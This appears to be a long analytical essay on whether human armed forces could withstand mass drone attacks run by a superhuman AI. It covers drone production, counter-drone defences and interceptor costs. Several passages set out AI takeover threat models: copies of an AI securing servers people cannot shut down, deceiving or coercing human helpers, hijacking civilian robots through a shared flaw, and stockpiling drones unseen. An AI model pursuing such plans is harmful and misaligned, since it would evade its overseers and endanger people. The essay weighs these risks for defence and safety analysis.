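# Could Human Militaries Hold Off Mass Drone Attacks Directed by a Superhuman AI?

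## What has to be judged, and the background it needs

Drones are aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that carry no crew. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, they have become essential at the front and important for strikes far behind it. People still steer most of them, but artificial intelligence could take over the steering, and then the planning of attacks and the design of the machines. The question is whether armed forces run by people could withstand very large numbers of drones directed by a superhuman AI, meaning one that outperforms the best human experts at planning, engineering and command but is still limited by physics, materials and energy. Nobody has fought such a war, so any answer has to extrapolate from wars in which people commanded both sides, and from exercises and calculations.

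People who disagree about the answer often have different endings in mind. Three are worth keeping apart:

- The defenders repel the attack. They destroy or divert nearly all the drones, and their losses hardly affect what they can do next.
- The defenders blunt the attack. Many drones get through and the losses are heavy, but the government still governs and the forces still fight.
- Organised defence collapses. Orders no longer reach units that could carry them out, and the defenders lose people and equipment faster than they can replace them.

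Defence planners already aim for something close to the middle outcome. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) studied American counter-drone defences in *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They conclude that even the US military will not shoot down every drone, and they set the goal at resilience, which means that a force absorbs the attack, adjusts and completes its main missions. One of their cases is al-Asad airbase in Iraq, where militias sent two drones on 17 October 2023. American troops shot down one, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several people. A drone that gets through is called a "leaker", and a single leaker is little evidence of which of the three outcomes is under way. The strikes that began that month were mostly small, and American crews stopped most of them, but over time the strikes ran down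 interceptor stocks and reduced readiness. A defence that blunts every attack for a month could still collapse in the third month, so the judgement needs to specify a period of time as well as a scale.

### The drones, and what stops them

FPV ("first-person view") drones are among the smallest. A pilot steers them through the drone's own camera, usually over a few tens of kilometres at most. One-way attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 fly hundreds of kilometres to a target and explode on it. Surveillance drones find targets for other units and may carry no weapons themselves. Larger reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper cost far more. Pettyjohn and Campbell cover only the smaller classes, which have spread the most and pose the problems least familiar to ordinary air defences.

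A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements, not just many drones in the air at once. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, drew this distinction in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. He said the tens of thousands of drones at the Ukrainian front mostly fly by remote control and do not really cooperate. Drones that work together are a much greater threat than the same number each looking for a target on its own.

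To stop a drone, defenders have to detect it, identify it as hostile, choose a weapon, fire, and check whether the shot worked. They usually have only minutes to do this. Detection is often the hardest step, because small drones fly low and slowly, while most air-defence radars were built to find fast, high-flying jets. Radar also gives away its own position. Passive sensors, such as the microphones Ukraine has hung on mobile-phone towers to pick up the engine noise of Shaheds, avoid this problem but tend to locate targets less precisely. Cheap radio detectors miss any drone that flies a preprogrammed route and sends no signal. Identification gets harder when both armies fly the same commercial models.

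Defenders engage drones in layers because every weapon has a gap that another has to cover. The outermost layer is usually fighter aircraft and warships, which can intercept drones hundreds of kilometres from the target. The table summarises Pettyjohn and Campbell's assessment of the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false navigation signals | Cuts the pilot's radio link or throws off satellite positioning | Short range; weak against drones that need neither signal |
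| Guns | Fire many cheap rounds, ideally with radar or laser aiming | Short range; heavy use of ammunition |
| Rockets and missiles | Hit precisely, at ranges that rise with price | Cost; small stocks |
| Interceptor drones | Wait overhead and ram the attacker | Slower than missiles; must outrun the target |
| High-energy lasers | Burn the drone with a beam, without ammunition | One target at a time; bad weather; need for power and cooling |
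| High-power microwaves | Disable the electronics of many drones at once | Range of a few kilometres; risk to friendly electronics |
| Shelter, nets, camouflage, decoys | Hide the target or limit the damage | Do not stop the drone; extra armour and dispersal slow the defenders |

Microwave weapons are the only layer of defense that seems suited to a true swarm, but they work at such short range that if they fail, there is no time for a second attempt. Shelter determines how much damage each drone that gets through can do, which largely determines whether the defenders blunt the attack or collapse.

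Militaries must also decide which units should hold these weapons. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper by Watling and Bronk for the Royal United Services Institute in London, recommends linking the point defence of airbases and other critical sites to national and allied air defence. Its recommendations, which the Wilson Center also carries, include detection and jamming equipment for every platoon, and anti-aircraft guns and interceptors for every battalion. Britain already has a system for airbases that combines detection, electronic warfare and missiles, according to Army Recognition's *UK Deploys ORCUS, NINJA and Rapid Sentry Counter-Drone System*. Few forces have all these layers of defence, and even fewer have them in large numbers.

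### The case that humans would lose

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argued that AI could defeat all of humanity combined, even without being superintelligent. His argument starts from an AI that can do everything a person working remotely on a computer can, but no more. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

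The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. Some would secure servers that people could not shut down, perhaps with help from human allies they had paid, deceived or threatened. They would then build weapons or take over those that people had already connected to AI. Karnofsky assumes the hostile intent and the coordination, and considers only what would follow.

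The arithmetic depends less on any date than on the ratio of the computing power needed to train an AI to that needed to run it, and it has held up as a reason to take the numbers seriously. The later steps are less well supported. Karnofsky offered them as examples of how things might go, and several hundred million remote workers do not by themselves produce an airframe or a warhead. Coordination is also uncertain, since one reader objected that even small differences between the goals of powerful AIs might end their cooperation. Karnofsky answered that the question lay outside the argument, but that AIs from very similar training processes had at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals.

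Scharre worries about speed and command. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, a limit that software doesn't have. Today 10,000 drones in the air need about 10,000 pilots, but one person might launch a hundred autonomous drones with a single instruction, and another copy of the software costs almost nothing. As each side speeds up to match the other, war could reach what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human control. People would then be roughly in the position of a coach, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in the play. Scharre replied "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" when Science Focus, a British magazine, asked how humanity would fare if an AI did declare war.

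Scharre nevertheless expects the shift to machine-speed war to take several decades, mainly because armed forces are slow to buy new technology and slower to work out how to use it. In the excerpts that Rodriguez, the interviewer, published alongside the conversation, Scharre estimates that the US military is five years, perhaps ten, behind the frontier in adopting AI. His forecast is only somewhat reassuring, because it is about human institutions, and an AI that raised its own force would not have to overcome pilots' culture or persuade a procurement office. Scharre also admits that the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised him.

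### The case that humans would contain it

An AI that has no army to reform would have to acquire one. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, based a sceptical essay on this point. He argued that intelligence helps, but that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would begin with none of them. In the discussion below the essay, he responded to Karnofsky's argument by supposing that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Even then, he argued, a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would notice what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport before it could have a factory, which might take years, and the US government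 would probably see the deliveries. Scattered workshops might make many small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also takes heavy equipment. He grants that a superintelligent AI might think of something that he cannot.

This seems right about tanks and warships. It is less certain for cheap drones, which share many parts with civilian goods, and it does not apply if a government builds the force and then loses control of it.

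Lee also argues, in another Understanding AI discussion, that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a new rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader countered that engineers build skyscrapers to new designs without first learning from collapsed prototypes, and that a clever enough designer might need only a few tests, run in parallel. The reader may well be right about the airframe of a small drone. But the drone's performance against a defender who keeps changing tactics is much harder to simulate, and Scharre expects AI systems to perform worse in war than in peacetime tests for the same reason.

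Existing militaries also start with a large material lead in bases, stockpiles, trained people and supporting industry. Scharre expects the limits of production, transport and maintenance to persist in AI-driven war, and thinks an AI takeover would probably require armed forces far more automated than today's. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, which treats human extinction by AI as a serious possibility, the AI would be most exposed to outside strikes while building its robotic infrastructure.

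The outcome also depends on how people behave under attack. On paper, Russia should have beaten Ukraine within thirty days, and Scharre was among the analysts who expected it to. Ukraine held out because of its morale, leadership and cohesion. The scholar Kenneth Payne has argued that AI may cancel part of this advantage because drone swarms never tire, though Scharre is not sure that Payne is right. Human defenders would keep their own will to fight in any case, but they could not win by breaking the attacker's will, which is how defenders have often won past wars.

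### Three assumptions that can settle the matter in advance

Much of the dispute depends on what each side assumes before looking at any evidence, including the size of the AI's lead in intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that forecasts of AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Past wars are a fair guide if the lead is modest, but a poor one if it resembles the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because people fought all of them against other people. Even an AI with a very large lead would still need materials to make explosives and aircraft engines.

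Another question is how long the AI can prepare unseen, since a war after six months of hidden production would be very different from one after six years. Lee expects humans to discover the preparations long before the threat becomes global. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points to civil wars, where open fighting can start soon after rebels see a chance to coordinate.

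Perhaps the most important question is whether the AI already controls weapons when the fighting starts. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can operate existing robots and tools through a computer. The two camps are surprisingly close on this question. Karnofsky thinks that AIs already running military drones could defend territory fairly easily. A reply in the discussion of the sceptical essay, apparently also by Lee, accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything, and recommends keeping it out of weapons and key infrastructure. To see how much this matters, suppose the defenders have 100,000 drones and the AI has 50,000. If the AI takes control of 40,000 of the defenders' drones, it has 90,000 to their 60,000 without building any new ones.

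With a small lead, no hidden build-up and no weapons at the outset, containment looks very likely. With the opposite on all three counts, defeat does. For the cases in between, a judge has to estimate:

- how many drones each side can build and launch in a day, and for how many days it can keep going;
- what the defender spends to stop one drone, compared with what that drone cost, and how many shots remain before resupply;
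- how many drones the defence can engage in the time available, and how much damage the leakers do;
- how much more the same drones achieve under superhuman control;
- how long each side takes to field an answer to a new weapon or tactic;
- how many sites and people need protection, and how much of this the defenders can lose and still fight and govern;
- how much of the AI's production, launching and computing the defenders can find and destroy, and how quickly the AI can replace it.

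## Estimating how many drones each side could field

The number of drones a side can field by a given day is its starting stock plus what its factories have built since. An AI could use drones that armed forces already let it run, take over civilian robots and drones, or have factories build new ones. Each source has a different maximum number of drones and leaves different traces. Today's production figures give a sense of scale for all three.

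### What four countries make now

Published totals often combine FPV drones with aircraft that fly a thousand kilometres, and production targets with deliveries. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). His figure of 20 million is a target that depends on foreign support. A day later, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, a NATO deputy commander, put the year's figure at 5 million. These two estimates come from allies and differ by a factor of two, so neither is a firm basis for planning.

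Long-range drones are a tiny part of both totals. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, annual output is about 110,000, or about 1% of Zelensky's figure of 10 million. Most of the other drones have to take off fairly close to their targets.

The most detailed figures for Russia come from Ukraine, its enemy. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in October that Russia makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. That total included about 4,000 jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 of the propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed-136. The agency estimated that Russia had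 about 6,200 Gerans of all models in reserve. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports a different estimate from the same month, with only 2,000 jet drones made a month but about 10,000 propeller-driven ones in stock.

Launches are easier to check than production, because the defenders can count them. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight newsletter, 2026) counted 6,421 long-range drones launched at Ukraine in November, 2,809 of them jet-powered. That total is close to the intelligence estimate of 6,000 attack drones a month. Forecasts have been less accurate. In mid-November Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet drones that month, according to *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). Owl Insight counted less than half that many, although its count focuses on night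 attacks and may miss some daytime launches.

Russia claims to have destroyed 19,105 Ukrainian drones in October and 15,848 in November. The October figure is about twice the number of long-range drones Ukraine would have made that month at its August rate. Russia may have counted smaller drones as well, or Ukraine may have increased production, but Owl Insight considers the Russian data heavily manipulated.

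Figures for China are scarce. Akila News' *ચીનની 'ડ્રોન ક્રાંતિ'* (2026) ("China's 'drone revolution'") gives a target of 100,000 one-way attack drones a year. This is thin evidence from a regional Indian outlet, and it doesn't show how many have been delivered. China's role in other countries' drone production is a better guide. Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that Ukraine and Russia each build millions of FPV drones a year from cheap Chinese components. Officials in Chongqing are also adapting car assembly lines to make drones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026). China could probably outbuild the other three countries together, but this is an inference from its supply chain.

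American numbers are far smaller. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). It ordered about 30,000 after a first competition and plans to buy about 60,000 after a second. On 25 August, the program's public tracker listed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order as delivered, though inspectors had not yet accepted all of the delivered drones. US forces in the Middle East received more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems this year, but over 24,000 were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

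### Military drones the AI already runs

If an armed force has put an AI in charge of its drones, the AI starts with the drones that force has in stock. The stock is much smaller than a year's production, because armies at war use up drones almost as fast as they arrive. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day, so if we assume Ukrainian units and depots held two weeks' supply, they would have under 400,000. Russia has 6,200 Gerans in reserve, fewer than it launches in a month.

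Most of the stock would also be useless to the AI without human help, because someone has to charge each FPV drone's battery and attach the explosive. So the estimate needs two more factors: the share of drones the AI could control without a person's consent, and the share of those that are armed and ready to launch. Automation matters more in this estimate than the size of the arsenal, because it can raise both shares. With 100,000 drones in stock, 30% under the AI's control and 20% of those ready, the AI has 6,000. If the force automates its depots and launchers until both shares reach 90%, the AI has 81,000.

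Outsiders would notice little beforehand, since the drones would be where they belong. The signs would be in the command network and could include orders that no officer gave, changed access rights, or drones that ignore a recall.

### Civilian robots and drones it takes over

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what a hostile state or a misaligned AI could do with other people's robots. Millions of robots, driverless cars and drones are already in use. If many of them share a software flaw, an attacker might hijack all of those at once with one malicious update. In the paper's most detailed scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and disrupt a third of US container shipping.

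The analysis does not estimate how many machines an attacker could take over. It covers only hijacking, and a footnote excludes AI-driven weapons that an enemy nation builds and deploys itself.

The paper does help with the limits. A robot without enough computing power on board cannot run a large AI model, so the attacker has to keep a radio link to it, and defenders can cut radio links. Specialised design limits the harm too, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do very little. Vermeer and colleagues suggest further safeguards that governments could require:

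- software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station;
- receivers through which authorities can order a robot to shut down safely;
- beacons that broadcast each robot's position and status, so that a silent or misplaced one stands out.

These safeguards are proposals, and a judge would have to find out how many machines have them. Rogue manufacturers could ignore the rules. A shutdown receiver is also another way into the robot, which an attacker could use if the AI stole the keys.

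As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose a country has 10 million civilian drones, 20% share a flaw the AI can exploit, half of those are charged and connected, and 5% of those can carry a load big enough to matter. The AI could then field 50,000 drones. In reality, the payload requirement probably reduces the total most, because most consumer drones are light and none comes with a warhead.

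The first attack also reveals the hijacking, so owners can then remove the batteries and manufacturers can fix the flaw. Hijacking might therefore add many drones to the attacking force on the first day but very few a month later.

### Drones that others build for it

New drones could be the largest source of supply, but they would take the longest to get. The main bottleneck varies by country.

Motors are the clearest example of a supply bottleneck. Roblin blames the slow American deliveries mainly on shortages of motors, batteries, chips, sensors, speed controllers and navigation systems, because US law bars the military from using Chinese ones. Small electric motors need strong magnets, which are usually made with rare-earth metals, and China supplies most of the rare earths in US weapons (Seck, 2026, *These Are The U.S. Weapons Most At Risk*). The US Army's drone effort has turned to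 Vulcan for magnets (Demarest, 2026, *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*). China tightened its export controls on drone engines, autopilots and communication systems from 18 November (Militarnyi, 2026, *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems*). This bottleneck would immediately limit an AI confined to American industry but would barely affect one that controlled Chinese industry.

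Batteries are less scarce than the American shortage suggests. If an FPV battery holds 0.2 kilowatt-hours, 10 million of them hold 2 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the batteries of 30,000 electric cars. A country with a large car industry can spare that much battery capacity. Simple drones need only cheap, common chips, but drones that find their own targets need better ones, and a new chip plant usually takes years to build.

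A shortage of airframes can also limit production. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents describing a Russian carbon-fibre plant that could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78%, but not until 2029.

Explosives are probably the hardest input to get quietly. Making 10 million FPV drones a year would take 10,000 tonnes of explosives, at one kilogram per drone. Making 6,000 Gerans a month would take another 3,600 tonnes a year, at 50 kilograms each. Civilian factories can switch from car parts to drone parts, but few can switch to military explosives, and governments watch the factories that already make them.

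Skilled labour matters most for complicated weapons. According to the same Ukrainian intelligence account published by NV, even Russia's experienced cruise-missile plants have had to take back whole batches of missiles that failed to separate cleanly from the bomber. Drone assembly uses little electricity, but chip plants, metal smelters and the AI's data centres use so much that it is hard to hide from a grid operator.

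All this assumes that people do the work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need a robotic economy before it could do without them. The AI runs on computers that need constant power, spare parts and repairs, so it would soon shut down if it killed or drove off the people who provide these. It would first need robots that can mine, generate power, make chips and build more robots. The essay predicts that humanoid robots would do much of this, because they can operate machinery designed for people, and identifies chip plants as the main difficulty. It gives a rough guess of around a year for the build-up, in a country the AI already rules through human puppets. The robotic economy would have to approach the size of the world economy, which would make it difficult to hide.

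The argument is convincing about an AI that wants to replace humanity. But it does not set a minimum for a six-month war, because an AI could fight one with workers it pays, deceives or coerces, and work out how to replace them later. The guess of a year looks too short. Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, even though it had a working state, a labour force and foreign suppliers throughout.

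Robots do not seem close to running such an economy in 2026. Automated lines now do part of the work in Russian drone plants, but that is far short of running mines, smelters and chip plants without people. In September 2025 Vermeer and colleagues called the market for humanoid robots nascent and saw many unsolved problems in the AI models that control them, though they thought a generally capable robot plausible in the near future. The American motor shortage also suggests that robots are not ready, because the Pentagon's contractors would have had good reason to staff a new component factory with general-purpose robots this year if the robots could do the work. This evidence could go out of date quickly, so anyone repeating the estimate should check it first.

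Until robots can do the work, the AI also runs the risk Lee described, that workers will report what they are making. New buildings and orders for motors, magnets and explosives would be further clues. If a government runs the programme, outsiders may see all of this and take it for ordinary rearmament.

### How fast defenders can mobilise

The same method applies to the defenders. Zelensky met scepticism when he first pledged a million drones a year, but by his own figures Ukraine now makes ten times that. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the country's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries to one agency rather than national production. Deliveries grew more slowly than contracts, which rose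 5.5 times. Money was apparently not the only limit, since €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused in October.

The American programme also had money, but its deliveries were late. Its eleven contractors were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, and after more than five, only three had finished. Deliveries averaged about 2,600 drones a month, a rate that would have to more than quadruple for the programme to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

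Drone quality did improve between the two competitions. In the first, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres, while in the second, all eleven models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports that the Army has also opened its depots to drone-part production.

In a war for survival, Congress could drop the ban on Chinese parts in a day, but China might not sell them. A human coalition that included China would start with most of the world's supply of cheap components. If the AI had taken over in China, the coalition would have to build much of that supply from scratch.

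### A hidden stockpile against a monthly rate

A side that starts with *S* drones and makes *P* a month will have had *S* + *P* × *t* drones to use after *t* months, if nobody bombs its factories. Two imaginary AI forces illustrate the trade-off between stock and production. One has hidden 54,000 drones and makes 2,000 a month, while the other has 6,000 and makes 10,000 a month, close to the Ukrainian estimate for Russia. The defenders have 20,000 drones and make 5,000 in the first month. Their output then grows at the pace of Ukraine's deliveries, a factor of 3.7 a year, or about 11.5% a month.

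| Cumulative drones available | AI with large hidden stock | AI with high production | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 54,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| After 1 month | 56,000 | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| After 3 months | 60,000 | 36,000 | 37,000 |
| After 6 months | 66,000 | 66,000 | 60,000 |

The two AI forces end up with equal totals, but one has a hidden stock that could swamp the defences in the first week, while the other has high production that would wear down interceptor stocks over months. In a six-month war, each extra 1,000 drones of monthly production is equivalent to 6,000 in the initial stock, but in a one-month war it is equivalent to only 1,000. Even if the defenders mobilised at Ukraine's pace, their output would only about double in six months, so they would fight mostly with the production lines they had at the start.

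Secrecy would also slow production. At 2,000 drones a month, the AI would need 27 months to build its hidden stock of 54,000. To finish in six months, it would have to make 9,000 a month without anyone noticing, nearly as many as Russia's whole long-range drone industry makes. If the defenders discovered the slower programme a year before it finished and the AI attacked at once, it would have 30,000 drones. If they discovered it three months before, it would have 48,000.

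The size of an attack also depends on how many drones a side can launch at once. Russia's largest attack in November used 707 drones, and the most that Russia claims to have shot down in one night is 1,441. At 1,441 launches a night, the hidden force would need more than five weeks to use up its stock. To launch everything in one night, it would need about 37 times as many launches, and enough launchers, fuel and human or robotic loading crews to support them. Those preparations might be easier to spot than the drones.

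## Comparing the cost of attack with the cost of interception

Most of the drones counted so far are cheap, and many of the weapons that can stop them are not. Analysts usually express the gap as a cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the defender spends to stop one drone by what that drone cost:

cost-exchange ratio = (price of one interceptor × shots per kill) ÷ price of the drone

At a ratio above 1, stopping a drone costs more than building it.

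The number of shots per kill depends on the interceptor and on how the crew fires. Suppose each shot has an 80% chance of success. A crew that fires once, checks the result and fires again only after a miss will use 1.25 shots per kill on average. A crew with no time to check fires two at once and uses about 2.1 per kill, but only 4% of targets survive both shots. Armed forces often accept the extra cost. The US Navy fires about two interceptors at each incoming missile, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, and Middle East Eye reports the same rule of thumb for air defence in the Gulf.

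### Three kinds of interceptor against a Shahed

The exact cost of a Shahed-type drone is not publicly known, but most recent estimates fall between $20,000 and $70,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses $35,000. CSIS chose that figure from estimates that ran up to about $80,000, which was a British analyst's guess after inspecting the parts of a captured drone. Ukrainian military intelligence puts Russia's current cost at about $70,000, according to UNITED24 Media, down from the $370,000 or more that Russia first paid for each drone.

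Sources disagree less about the price of each interceptor. A Patriot PAC-3 missile costs $3.9 million according to Small Wars Journal and $4.2 million according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Pettyjohn and Campbell list the APKWS, an old unguided rocket with a laser-guidance kit added, at $24,900, while the US Air Force's chief of staff put it at about $35,000, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*. The American Merops interceptor drone costs $15,000, according to Livingstone (2026) in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,100, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*.

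The middle column of the table assumes a $35,000 drone and two shots per kill. The range runs from one shot at the lowest price against a $70,000 drone to two shots at the highest price against a $20,000 drone.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | $3.9–4.2 million | about 220 | 56 to 420 |
| APKWS guided rocket | $25,000–35,000 | 2 (at $35,000) | 0.4 to 3.5 |
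| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,100 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.2 |

A Patriot missile costs more than a Shahed on any estimate of the Shahed's price, while a Sting costs less. Cheap interceptors miss more often, but even ten Stings per kill would cost only $21,000. Whether the guided rocket and the Merops cost less than a Shahed depends on which estimate of the Shahed's price is right.

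The cost ratio also depends on how many decoys the attacker mixes in. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The rest were decoys, which cost around $10,000 each according to the Kyiv Independent. With strike drones at $35,000, the average drone launched that month cost about $25,000. Two Merops interceptors fired at a decoy cost three times as much as the decoy, and defenders often can't tell decoys from strike drones because a growing share of decoys carry small warheads.

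### Whether a shot is worth its price

A ratio of 220 can still be a good trade if the drone is heading for something expensive. A fuller test asks whether

*p* × *h* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the interception works, *h* is the chance that the drone would otherwise have hit, *V* is the loss if it did, and *C* is what the defender gives up by firing.

If a drone has a 30% chance of hitting a transformer whose loss would cost $10 million, including the power cut, and interception works 90% of the time, firing saves $2.7 million on average. That is 180 times the price of a Merops interceptor but less than the price of one Patriot missile. With the same odds, defending a $300 million radar aircraft saves $81 million on average, far more than the price of two Patriots.

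Defenders already make rough estimates of *h*. During one attack in the Red Sea, an American destroyer intercepted three ballistic missiles and let a fourth go because it was off course. Israel often lets weapons fall on open ground to save interceptors, according to Middle East Eye. Late in its 2025 war with Iran, it also had to let some civilian areas be hit to protect strategic sites, To Vima reports. If an attacker had better aim, defenders would be able to safely ignore fewer of its drones.

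*C* is harder to estimate than it looks because it depends on how scarce interceptors are. When they are plentiful, *C* is roughly the price of one. When they are scarce, *C* is the damage that the interceptor could have prevented in a later attack, which may be far greater than its price.

Whether a defender can afford a given cost ratio also depends on its budget. Suppose an attacker spends $1 billion on drones at $35,000 each, which buys about 28,600. At two shots per kill, stopping them all would cost about $860 million with Merops, $2 billion with guided rockets and $223 billion with Patriots. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the Pentagon asked for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a war supplement. The United States could therefore afford a ratio of 2 against an attacker of that size, and perhaps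 even 20 for a while, but not 220. If the AI controlled a large economy and could match the US budget, even a ratio of 2 would probably be too high to sustain.

The simple ratio also omits radars, launchers and crews. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defence for one typical American base would cost about $74 million, plus at least $5 million a year to support. That comes to $124 million over ten years. This adds $1.24 million to the cost of each interception if the base stops 100 drones in that time, but only $12,400 if it stops 10,000. Defenders also have to equip bases that are never attacked. Equipping 100 bases would initially cost $7.4 billion, enough to buy about 210,000 drones at $35,000 each.

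### What ran short in the Red Sea

The Houthis, who control part of Yemen, began attacking shipping in the Red Sea in late 2023. American forces had shot down about 480 of their drones by January 2025. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, the Navy fired 120 SM-2 interceptors, 80 SM-6s, 20 SM-3s and 20 Evolved Seasparrows, together worth over a billion dollars. The Secretary of the Navy called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". These totals don't give a cost per drone, because the Navy fired many of the interceptors at Houthi missiles, and aircraft shot down some of the drones.

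By the fuller test the spending was defensible, since no Houthi weapon directly damaged an American warship. But a ship cannot easily reload its missile tubes at sea, and the Houthis were trying to use up the defenders' missiles as well as hit targets. Navy crews made this easier by following a doctrine of firing the longest-range weapon first, which is usually the most expensive. Ukraine does the opposite, engaging Shaheds first with gun trucks and saving Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles and for drones about to reach critical sites. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy consider something similar. A destroyer already carries 600 shells for its 5-inch gun, which sailors found could hit slow drones at short range.

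The American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan had a different shortage, of the Coyote, a small jet interceptor that costs about $125,000. It was the most reliable weapon of an Army brigade that shot down 93 of about 115 drones there between October 2023 and February 2024, but there were so few that soldiers moved them between eight bases almost every day. The Army had bought only 172 in 2022 and 203 in 2023. Coyotes were scarce even though the attackers usually sent one or two drones at a time and never more than five. The brigade also tried several prototype weapons that had passed tests in the United States, but all of them failed against real Iranian drones.

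Pettyjohn and Campbell's main finding is that the Pentagon has spent heavily on air defence for a decade without buying enough cheap interceptors. They also ran a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their long-range missiles. Three teams of American planners defended against scripted drone attacks. On the small Japanese island of Yonaguni, the defences could cover one another and coped with two of the three attacks. On Mindanao in the Philippines, where the airbases were about 100 miles apart, there were too few defences to cover them all. Because the attacks were scripted, the exercise is better evidence of where the planners ran short than of how often a real defence would fail. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that China would have more drones than American forces could shoot down, and they recommend large stocks of cheap short-range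 interceptors, more shelters, microwave weapons and AI-assisted command.

### What ran short in the war with Iran

The 2026 war tested much larger stocks. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war, and CSIS estimates that it used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the 39 days before a ceasefire. The fighting later resumed, and by the end of July only 759 to 827 were left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). Stocks of THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. Actual inventories are classified, so CSIS bases its estimates on budget documents and reported use.

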